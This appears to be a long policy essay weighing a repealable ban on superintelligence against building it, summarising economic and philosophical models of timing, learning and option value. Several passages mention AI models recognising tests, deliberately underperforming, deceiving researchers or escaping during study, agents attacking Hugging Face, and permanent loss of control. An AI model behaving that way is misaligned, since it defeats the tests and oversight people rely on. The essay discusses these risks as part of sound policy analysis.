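Building superintelligence also produces information, which is easy to copy. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can no longer withdraw the model, and no government can be sure of finding every copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such models as having "no undo button".

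This route is the least speculative because developers already publish weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats its risks as a shared international interest because they spread across borders irreversibly and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Publication also makes a model's future abilities harder to predict. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that later improvements can make a published model much more capable than it was when its developer tested it. A developer who judged a release safe might therefore be wrong a year later and unable to correct the mistake.

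Keeping the weights secret helps only if nobody steals them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Methods can also spread without the weights. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the cost of building a system with any given ability has fallen quickly. Once one company had built superintelligence, others would know it was possible and might need less money to build it themselves.

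Once weights and methods spread, governments can't return to a world in which nobody has them, but they still have other choices. They can punish misuse and strengthen their defences, and they may be able to control the chips that large models need. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety.

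With superintelligence, however, more copies would mean more chances of an outcome that closes off every later choice. Suppose 100 groups each have a copy, and each independently has a 1% chance of permanently losing control of it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with 1% for a single careful owner.

The spread of AI technology could also remove the option of a later ban. Scher and colleagues warn that some developments in AI would make it impossible to monitor a prohibition reliably, and that hardware is more likely to become widely distributed the longer countries delay an agreement. A government that plans to build superintelligence now and ban it if things go badly may find that a ban no longer works.

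### Why building may leave choices open

The argument that building superintelligence does not close off every later choice starts from the fact that development comes in stages. A company trains a model, tests it, gives it to a few users, releases it more widely and lets it run important systems. At most of these points the company can stop. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release, in which developers give a model to progressively larger groups, as a way to find faults before it is widely available. A government could let a company train a more capable model but forbid anyone to connect it to the electricity grid. Officials would then make a series of decisions, with new information before each one.

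That is a good reason to doubt any argument in which humanity's fate depends on the day a training run finishes. But stages preserve choice only if people can tell when to stop and are willing to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when researchers are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for models that deliberately underperformed and found none, but it says its monitoring could have missed some. Competition may also push companies to skip or rush stages.

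A superintelligence that stayed under control would be reversible in a more important way, because its operators could shut it down. Greater intelligence doesn't logically imply resistance to shutdown. If engineers could build a system that could reliably be shut down, its owners could use it for a year, decide it was a mistake and turn it off. Other people would still know how to build one, but humanity would not be stuck with the system. This option would last only as long as the owners were willing to use it and society could manage without the system.

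In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a sudden transition is coming. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new methods even when the technology improves quickly. They also argue that a very capable system gains power only when people give it access, and that people can limit that access with ordinary tools such as audits and security controls. On this view, people would have many opportunities to correct mistakes.

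If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, sudden extinction and sudden loss of control are much less likely than advocates of a ban believe. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that before 2030 AI progress will slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. A gradual transition could still be irreversible, since dependence can build up over decades, but it would give people much longer to notice the danger.

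A successful superintelligence could give later generations more choices than they would otherwise have, by helping to protect civilisation from other dangers it already faces that could end all choice, such as an engineered pandemic. Bengio and colleagues note that existing AI can help people find security flaws before attackers do and may speed up the development of medical countermeasures, but they warn that the same abilities can help attackers. A superintelligence might help both defenders and attackers far more.

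Suppose, again with invented figures, that without superintelligence there is a 10% chance per century of some other disaster that ends all later choice, and that a successful superintelligence would cut this to 1%. Suppose also that building it has an 80% chance of success and that every failure ends all choice. The probability that people still have choices after five centuries would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%, without superintelligence, and 0.8 × 0.99⁵, or about 76%, if they built it now. Building would be more likely to preserve choice than never building, despite a 20% chance of ending it immediately.

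The same figures don't support building immediately. A ten-year ban would expose people to the other dangers for only a decade longer, reducing their chance of keeping any choices by about 1%. The delay would make up for that loss if it raised the chance of success from 80% to about 81%. The example also rests on the optimistic assumption that every success would leave people free to choose. A system powerful enough to stop anyone on Earth from releasing a pathogen might also be powerful enough to stop them from changing their government.

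### The choices that building is certain to end

Building superintelligence is certain to end one option, that of never having built it. Even if its owners deleted it the next day, people would know that it was possible, and some would know how to do it again. This loss is close to trivial by itself, since every action is irreversible in that sense. It becomes serious if the knowledge makes a later ban much harder to enforce.

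Only some outcomes of building superintelligence would end all later choice. Extinction would, and a permanent loss of control might, depending on what the AI did with its power. Lock-in would end choice over whatever somebody had fixed, which could be a single law or the whole structure of society. A controlled superintelligence that people can shut down would close off very little. Building is therefore irreversible in every case, but in a sense that matters little. The argument for a ban depends on a stronger sense, and people dispute how likely building is to be irreversible in that sense.

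The difference can change which policy is better. The earlier example gave building an 80% chance of success, worth 100 units, and treated every failure as a permanent catastrophe worth −300. With a 10% chance of decisive learning, waiting was worth 23.4 units and building now was worth 20. Suppose instead that people could recover from half of the failures, and that each of those was worth −20 in total. The average failure would then be worth −160, so building now would be worth 80 − 0.2 × 160 = 48. Waiting would be worth about 46, so the official should build.

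She should wait only if fewer than about 32% of failures are recoverable. If a perfect test were certain to arrive during the ban, waiting would be better unless more than about 93% were recoverable. An advocate who expects people to learn a great deal during a ban can therefore accept that most failures would be recoverable, but if she expects them to learn little, her argument works only if most failures would be permanent.

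## What can be learned while a ban is in force

How much people learn during a ban depends on what they need to find out. Some knowledge comes with time, even if nobody builds a more capable system. A ban allows this learning by waiting, which can take a lot of work, such as developing a theory of alignment or testing existing models. Other knowledge comes only from building or deploying more capable systems, and a ban stops much of this learning by doing.

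Most of the questions that matter for lifting a ban need some of each.

| Subject | What people could learn by waiting | What they could learn only by doing |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | How to make a superintelligence pursue what people intend, in principle | Whether the theory's assumptions hold for a real system |
| Tests on weaker systems | Whether safety methods work on existing models | Whether the same methods work on more capable models |
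| Institutions | Whether governments can monitor data centres and enforce limits | Whether they can supervise a superhuman system in use |
| Public judgment | What people want after years of debate | What people want after living with more capable AI |

Waiting could therefore prepare people well for superintelligence without telling them whether a particular system would be safe.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) divides earlier economic work on regulating new technologies by the kind of learning it considers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) considers learning by waiting, in which knowledge comes with time. A 2025 paper by Joshua Gans on how fast to adopt AI considers learning by doing, in which knowledge comes from use. The drawbacks of going slowly depend heavily on which kind of learning is assumed. Under learning by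 waiting, slower adoption postpones a technology's benefits but not the discovery of its harms, and less of the technology is in use when the harms come to light. Under learning by doing, slower adoption postpones the discovery too, and a complete ban prevents it.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, put both kinds of learning into one model. A firm chooses the level of a technology, such as how capable or widely deployed its AI is. In each period the firm can raise the level or keep it the same, but never lower it. Nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad for society, but a higher level means larger gains if it is good and larger losses if it is bad.

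How much people know about a technology depends on its level and on how much time has passed. On a given date, they know at least as much at a higher level as they would at a lower one, and at a given level, they know at least as much later as they would earlier. Some facts can be learned only with both a higher level and more time. For example, a side effect might appear only after a technology has been in large-scale use for several years. People wouldn't discover such an effect by waiting twenty years at today's level of AI, or by building up rapidly afterwards.

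The regulator faces a firm whose interests differ from society's. The firm may gain more than its share if the technology is good, or bear less than its share of the harm if it is bad. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, and she can't tell how much more it knows. She could respond with a tax, a fixed cap or something more complicated. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level and lets her raise the cap as evidence arrives. The firm is free to choose any level up to the cap. To set the cap, the regulator works out what she would do if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information.

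Their first theorem is that no other policy gives a better worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and however much it favours risk. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator controlling the technology directly, so no policy can guarantee more than that, and the cap does guarantee it. A firm that always goes up to the cap follows the path the regulator would have chosen. A firm that stays below it has learned something discouraging, or wants to keep the level low in case bad news arrives later. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, a step that looks too risky to the firm is too risky for society as well.

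The second theorem assumes that the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Among policies that give the best guarantee against both unknown information and unknown preferences, the adaptive speed limit is then the only one that is time-consistent. This means that the regulator will never reach a point where some other policy would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. She doesn't need to commit in advance, because the cap on each date is what she would choose with the information she has then. A policy that paid the firm more as it approached the cap might give the same guarantee, but the regulator would later want to withdraw the payments, since without them the firm would sometimes stop sooner, to society's benefit.

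A repealable ban, unlike a permanent one, can work like an adaptive speed limit, with the cap staying at today's level until the evidence justifies raising it. The theorems don't establish that the cap should start at today's level. The right starting level depends on how likely the technology is to be bad and how quickly evidence will arrive.

The model also shows that a temporary ban is pointless if people learn nothing merely from the passage of time. In that case, the regulator could learn everything she ever would by raising the level step by step in the first period, and she would never change the level she stopped at.

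Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model so that a bad technology can become good over time, for instance because safety research succeeds. This happens no faster at higher levels than at lower ones. In this extension, an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, and waiting makes the technology safer as well as giving people information.

These results assume a regulator who can enforce the cap perfectly against a single firm with no rivals, has society's interests at heart and interprets her evidence correctly. Time-consistency means that such a regulator would have no reason to abandon the policy, but a successor with other aims might abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

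They also consider the 2023 call for a six-month pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack is an example of learning by doing, since people found out what the agents would do by running them, but it doesn't prove that a pause in 2023 would have been wise.

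### Studying the system before deploying it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once the real system exists. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people alive today should want to launch superintelligence, given that many of them will die while they wait. He doesn't distinguish sharply between superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI).

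Bostrom's multiphase model has two main phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could deploy. Safety researchers make moderate progress then, because they can study only earlier systems and don't know what the final design will be. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before developers deploy the system. For the first few weeks or months, progress is very rapid, because researchers can examine the real system, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". Progress remains fast for about another year, returns to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years, and finally becomes very slow as researchers run out of problems they can readily solve.

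Suppose, for illustration, that launching superintelligence now would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of research without the real system removes 5% of the remaining risk. After ten years, the risk would be about 12%. If one year of research with the real system would halve the initial risk, it would fall from 20% to 10% in that year.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause after the system exists lasts months or a few years. It is often worth speeding up Phase 1, the period before the system exists, because research is most productive in the phase that follows. He summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban on building superintelligence would instead keep research in Phase 1, so it would never reach the more productive phase.

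Bostrom assumes these rates of progress, and nobody has measured them. His model also assumes that an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can study the undeployed system safely. An advocate of a ban would dispute this, because a superintelligence might escape or deceive researchers during the study. In the example, a year of studying the real system leaves people safer than ten years of research without it only if the study has less than about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe.

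Bostrom's testing model adds uncertainty about how dangerous the system is. When the system first exists, its risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the remaining risk by 20%. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing the test, so dangerous systems usually fail and fairly safe ones usually pass.

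By the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40%. If the system passes, the decision-maker should lower her estimate to about 24%, and if it fails, she should raise it to about 64%. She then decides whether to launch or to keep working.

The best policy therefore has no fixed launch date. The system launches early if it keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them. Bostrom notes that the tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. A system that recognised the tests could make them even less informative.

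Like this policy, a conditional ban ends when people have the right evidence rather than on a fixed date. But Bostrom's tests begin only once AGI exists. Officials who ban AGI development would have to rely on tests of weaker systems, which may not show how a stronger one would behave.

### When to do the safety research first

The economist Li Gan considers how to divide safety research between earlier and later stages of development when nobody knows how productive the research will be. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) imagines a regulator who wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that, to keep a rival from overtaking the leading lab, no stage of development will arrive more than a year late.

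Gan's numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the same example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of it along the way.

One policy that can keep both promises is "learn-then-replay". The lab stops improving its AI for a time and devotes all its computing power to safety research. It then follows its original development path, with every stage delayed by the length of the pause. Gan assumes that the lab's computing power doubles every six months. After a one-year pause, the lab can therefore repeat the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety research.

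The policy fulfills both promises if two conditions hold. First, the lab's existing model must be below the risk ceiling from the start, because the lab hasn't yet gained any safety knowledge. Second, what the lab then learns must be enough to keep the risk below the ceiling at the most dangerous point of later development, even if safety research is as unproductive as the regulator thinks possible.

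In Gan's scenario, a year of learning satisfies the second condition if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply. At that level, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. If productivity is below 57%, no policy can satisfy both promises. The lab has to halve the final model's risk about 5.8 times. At full productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so the total is at least 17.2 months, which is 57% of the 30 months the deadline allows.

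By the same calculation, if safety research were only a tenth as productive, the work would take at least 172 months, or more than 14 years. A lab with a rival a year behind couldn't wait that long, but countries that had agreed to an enforced international ban could, provided the ban allowed safety research on the scale Gan assumes.

It can be better to pause later, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and lessons from weaker models may become less useful as AI changes. Gan works out when this is the case. The extra protection a later pause gives the rest of development, compared with an earlier one, must outweigh the protection missing in the months before it, plus any increase in the danger of standing still with a stronger model.

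Gan compares twelve-month pauses that begin at different points in the 18 months. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, pausing at the start is best, and it cuts the risk from 75% to about 15%. Pausing at the start is still best if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If productivity stays constant but half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause begins about two months in, though waiting gains almost nothing. Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if both happen, in which case the best pause begins after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

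Bostrom's and Gan's recommendations differ partly because their models assume the danger arises at different times. In Bostrom's models the catastrophe comes at launch, so he recommends getting the real system quickly and studying it before deploying it. In Gan's model each month with a dangerous system adds risk, as does each step towards a stronger one, so knowledge gained early protects people for longer.

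Gan's result gives only limited support for a ban, though. The lab in the scenario starts with an AI that can already automate software engineering, and it uses rapidly growing computing power for safety research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would probably stop development well before that point. Researchers would then have more time, but the AI systems they could study and use in their work would be much weaker.

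### Whether anyone can show safety without building

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that a conditional ban could make its own conditions impossible to meet by forbidding the research that would show whether superintelligence is safe. He debated the October 2025 statement with Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, hosted by Liron Shapira. Ball said that researchers cannot settle the safety question by speculating. "You have to actually build the thing to some extent", he said, and study it in a constrained setting.

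A government could exempt an approved group from the ban, but Ball thinks that would create a dangerous monopoly, perhaps a global cartel of governments. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes him calling such an institution "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

Ball objects specifically to the promise that the ban will end. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as writing that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement, was surprised, because he had assumed the conditions were there to appeal to people like Ball. A permanent ban avoids Ball's problem, but only because it is never meant to be lifted, so nobody needs to learn anything in order to lift it.

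Tegmark replied that companies in other industries have to show that a product is safe enough before they can sell it. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must calculate, even before it starts construction, that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Tegmark wants AI companies to make a similar case to independent experts.

The reactor is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can show something is safe before building it. But engineers can make that calculation because they understand the physics and can test the parts. There is no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. Ball added that aviation regulators set standards for parts such as turbine blades rather than requiring proof that a plane will never crash. He doubts that anyone could write equivalent standards for a system as general as AI.

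The statement calls for a "broad scientific consensus" rather than proof, which weakens Ball's argument. Scientists might reach that consensus from theory, tests on existing models and experiments with parts of a new system. Mowshowitz, who also signed the statement, doesn't think anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Ball says only that researchers must build "big parts" of the system. If he is right, they could still gather the evidence for repeal under a ban that allowed closely supervised work on those parts, but probably not under one that stopped all such work.

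### How much learning survives a research ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to ban research into better AI algorithms as well as the training of more powerful systems. *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that algorithms affect how much hardware a developer needs. A single paper in 2017 made it practical to train useful language models on specialised commercial chips. If another breakthrough made it possible to train a powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would need much more intrusive measures to prevent superintelligence, and those measures would fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know whether AI is one breakthrough or five away from being able to build smarter AI by itself.

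They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. But they expect that making it illegal to publish new ones would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. The figure is a guess, but research would plausibly slow greatly without open publication or corporate funding.

Bostrom also warns that if algorithms and hardware keep improving during a pause, they create an overhang, and AI may advance explosively when the pause ends. People would then have to learn by doing in a hurry, without the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In a more extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control it. A research ban would reduce the part of the overhang that comes from algorithms.

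A law that suppressed better algorithms would reduce what could be learned during a ban. It could easily suppress some safety research, because research on why a training method makes a model deceptive might also reveal how to train models more efficiently. Studies of existing models could continue if the law protected that work. Work on institutions would hardly suffer, and officials might learn more about enforcement because they would have more to enforce. The public could keep debating whether it wanted superintelligence, though with no experience of anything more capable than existing AI.

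Yudkowsky and Soares hope biotechnology will produce more intelligent researchers, whom Bostrom calls "genetically engineered supergeniuses", and are relying on them to make up for the lost research. If the engineering had to be done before birth, the first of them would need roughly 25 years to grow up and train. They might then solve problems in alignment theory that no one else has solved, and learn more from the same experiments on weak systems. But if some facts about superintelligence can be learned only by building one, even these researchers would have to build one to learn them. Ball's objection would apply to them too.

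Under the widest ban, learning is therefore slower for a longer time. In the earlier example, with an 80% chance of success, a one-period ban was worthwhile only if the chance of decisive learning was above about 3.7%. Suppose the period is a decade, a limit on training leaves a 5% chance of decisive learning, and a wider ban on research cuts this to 2.5%. A decade-long limit on training would then be better than building now, but a decade-long research ban would be worse.

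But if the research ban kept the prohibition enforceable for fifty years, the total chance of decisive learning would be about 12%. Whether the longer wait is worthwhile depends on how well people expect building now to go. With a discount factor of 0.9 per decade, a success after fifty years is worth only 59% as much as a success today, which is a large loss to someone who expects building now to go well. Yudkowsky and Soares consider catastrophe almost certain, so they would lose very little by learning slowly.

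## What is lost for good while a ban lasts

The examples so far account for delay only by applying a discount factor, such as 0.9 per decade, to the value of a later success. Critics of a ban object that a number like this hides what people would lose. A later government can lift a ban, but it cannot bring back people who died while the ban was in force. If a superintelligence would have saved them, a ban that was later lifted did them the same irreversible harm as a permanent one.

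Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. This comes to about 62 million a year, or 620 million during a ten-year ban. He expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

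These deaths are irreversible in a serious sense, unlike the lost afternoon in Sunstein's tennis example. But they accumulate gradually, and the survivors can lift the ban at any point, whereas extinction would leave nobody to respond. In the theory of option value, the deaths are a loss from waiting. The asymmetry between banning and building remains, but the deaths could easily outweigh it.

### Where the 97% figure comes from

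Bostrom begins by comparing only two policies, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people alive today will live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

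Let x be the probability that launching kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so launching is better as long as x is below about 97%.

The limit is high because the assumed gain is large. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The limit also falls if people value distant years less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's model values the 40-year life at about 18 years today and the longer life originally assumed at about 33, so the limit drops to about 44%.

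When a reader of his post took the 97% as an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied that this description would be misleading. The calculation shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, and it leaves out much that people care about. For example, he observes in his paper that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. The calculation also has little bearing on a repealable ban, because it compares launching now only with never launching.

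### How long people alive today should wait

Waiting can make a launch safer. Bostrom next supposes that a launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. In the formula below, r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines (about 0.105 if the share is 10%). The annual death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, or 1/40 and 1/1,400. The wait that gives people alive today the highest life expectancy is

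t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)] years.

If the result is negative, they do best to launch at once.

| Share of risk removed each year | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
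| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95% risk and 1% progress, Bostrom's own table has 14 years, apparently by mistake, since his formula gives 31.)

The longest waits are justified when safety work moves at a moderate speed. A short wait is enough if the work is very fast. If it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk hardly changes, so waiting is worthwhile only if the danger is extreme.

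If safety work achieves nothing, the choice is again between now and never, and never launching is better in Bostrom's model if the risk is high enough. The risk has to exceed 97% with no discounting, but 50% is enough with a 3% discount rate. In that second case, if safety work removes just 0.1% of the risk each year, the best choice becomes waiting 142 years. About 97% of the people alive today would have died by then in the model, so for them the result is much the same as a permanent ban. An advocate of a permanent ban could cite these cases, but would have to believe that the danger is very great and that research will barely reduce it.

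A better quality of life after the launch is a reason to go sooner, while aversion to risk is a reason to wait. One version of the model combines a 3% discount rate, life that is twice as good after success, and moderate risk aversion. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 8.4 years, when the risk is still 21%.

The formula probably exaggerates the cost of a short delay. Its annual death rate of 2.5% gives the right life expectancy but predicts too many deaths in the first years. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population per year, because most people are decades away from old age. If the formula used 0.75%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would rise from eight months to about 11 years. That is too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but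 it suggests a wait of years rather than months.

Some people also lose much more than others by waiting. A thirty-year ban would probably outlast an 80-year-old but not a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner than one that weighs everyone equally.

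### What the life-expectancy argument leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström attacks this whole way of reasoning, although he names Bostrom as one of the strongest influences on his views about AI. He first objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Bostrom openly leaves future generations for later work, but Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as just the output of a calculation. Häggström argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when a catastrophe could come before they publish the rest.

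Häggström also objects that the calculation measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He expects most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He doesn't cite a survey, but he is surely right that people want things for the world beyond their own survival. Readers of Bostrom's post, for example, said they wanted their children to live happily and the world not to end.

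Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. The wish for humanity to continue isn't offset in this way, because it has no obvious counterpart that favors an earlier launch.

Another reader made this point with a thought experiment. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would consider it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is worse than the certain deaths, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

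Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the outcomes are equally bad by some measure. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. These are good reasons to condemn the lottery more strongly than the gamble on the technology, but they don't address the loss of everyone's descendants. He also said that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people as the correct view, all things considered. He defends it as one part of a more complex view, and thinks that part is worth examining separately.

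Häggström's last objection is that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not require everyone on Earth to agree, because he accepts that this would amount to a blanket prohibition. A ban could also lack majority consent, since most people might prefer to take the risk for a longer life, but they could still repeal it.

The argument also assumes that a successful launch would extend lives, and in Bostrom's main models everyone's death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. A real superintelligence would have to find the treatments, and people would have to make and deliver them to billions of patients. Bostrom expects clinical trials and the time needed to scale up globally to slow medical advances from AI just short of AGI. A superintelligence might shorten these steps, but its owners might also keep the treatments for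 themselves or price them out of reach. Each year between a successful launch and the arrival of treatment reduces the number of deaths that can be blamed on a ban.

Medicine may also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with about the same risk of dying as people now face in less than 10 years. Some readers complained that he didn't estimate how likely such progress is, which depends partly on the ban. If medical researchers can keep building specialised AI, fewer people will die during the ban than if the law stops their work too.

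### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion when he counted future people in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that standard utilitarians should try to make it as likely as possible that humanity eventually settles the universe, rather than try to settle it as soon as possible. He held this view despite believing that every year of delay loses a vast number of lives that might have been worth living. His estimate of that loss rests on the idea that very advanced technology could support an enormous population living happy lives across the accessible universe.

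Suppose an advanced civilisation would last a billion years and every year of it would be equally valuable. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value. Raising the chance of reaching such a civilisation by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total, as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose. On these assumptions, each year of delay loses an enormous amount in absolute terms, but a negligible amount compared with the gain from even a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

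This doesn't justify a delay of ten million years. The delay has to reduce the risk, and humanity has to survive the wait. In a 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom summarises, humanity reaches a safe future only if it avoids every other catastrophe before the launch and the launch then succeeds. Waiting makes a successful launch more likely but gives other catastrophes more time to happen. The best time to launch is when the annual proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the annual chance of some other catastrophe.

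For example, suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year. If another year of research would raise the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 81%, the proportional improvement is about 1.2%, which is more than the hazard, so humanity should wait. If it would raise the chance from 99% to 99.1%, the improvement is only about 0.1%, which the hazard cancels out, so waiting longer gains nothing.

If the risk from superintelligence declines at a constant rate r and the background hazard is h, then under this rule launch should come when the remaining risk has fallen to h/(h + r). Under the formula for people alive today, it should come at (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is almost the same expression with an individual's risk of death in place of humanity's risk of extinction. Much of the disagreement about timing is therefore about which of these two risks should determine when to launch. In Bostrom's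 model, an individual's risk of death is 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% assumed here for humanity's risk of extinction.

The table applies both rules to a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year. The third row uses an idea that a reader of Bostrom's post tested, in which people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations.

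| Policy | Wait | Risk of extinction at launch | Life expectancy of people alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | none | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| Best for people alive today | 9 years | 32% | 774 years | 68% |
| Give up a tenth for later generations | 22 years | 16% | 697 years | 82% |
| Best for humanity's survival | 64 years | 2% | 312 years | 92% |

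Even the most selfish policy in this example includes a nine-year wait. A modest concern for posterity more than doubles the wait and halves the risk. But with a 64-year wait, about four-fifths of the people alive today would die before the launch in this model, and those who care mainly about existing people can reasonably object to that.

A permanent ban does badly in both models if safety keeps improving. People alive today would live only 40 more years on average, and a constant background hazard would eventually destroy humanity. Under Binder's rule, it would be better to launch at some point even if superintelligence stayed very dangerous, because a small chance of lasting safety is better than none. That conclusion gives no weight to the centuries that people might live through before the background hazard destroyed humanity.

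### Other catastrophes that superintelligence might prevent

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) is mainly about the size of the background hazard. McAleese distinguishes two kinds of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. State risks, such as asteroids or nuclear war, build up for as long as people remain vulnerable to them. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the invention of a dangerous technology. Launching superintelligence is a step risk, but a successful launch might reduce most other existential risks.

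McAleese takes his figures for other dangers from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. The state risks (natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage) together add only about 0.003% a year. For AI, McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. If these were the only dangers, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

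Step risks are much larger. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. Together they come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese considers these risks the best argument for building superintelligence quickly. If an aligned superintelligence came first, it might help humanity handle the other technologies safely, so people would face one major danger instead of several.

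Hurrying leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese prefers slowing down all dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy called differential technological development. So a ban on superintelligence would do less harm if governments also restricted the tools for making new pathogens.

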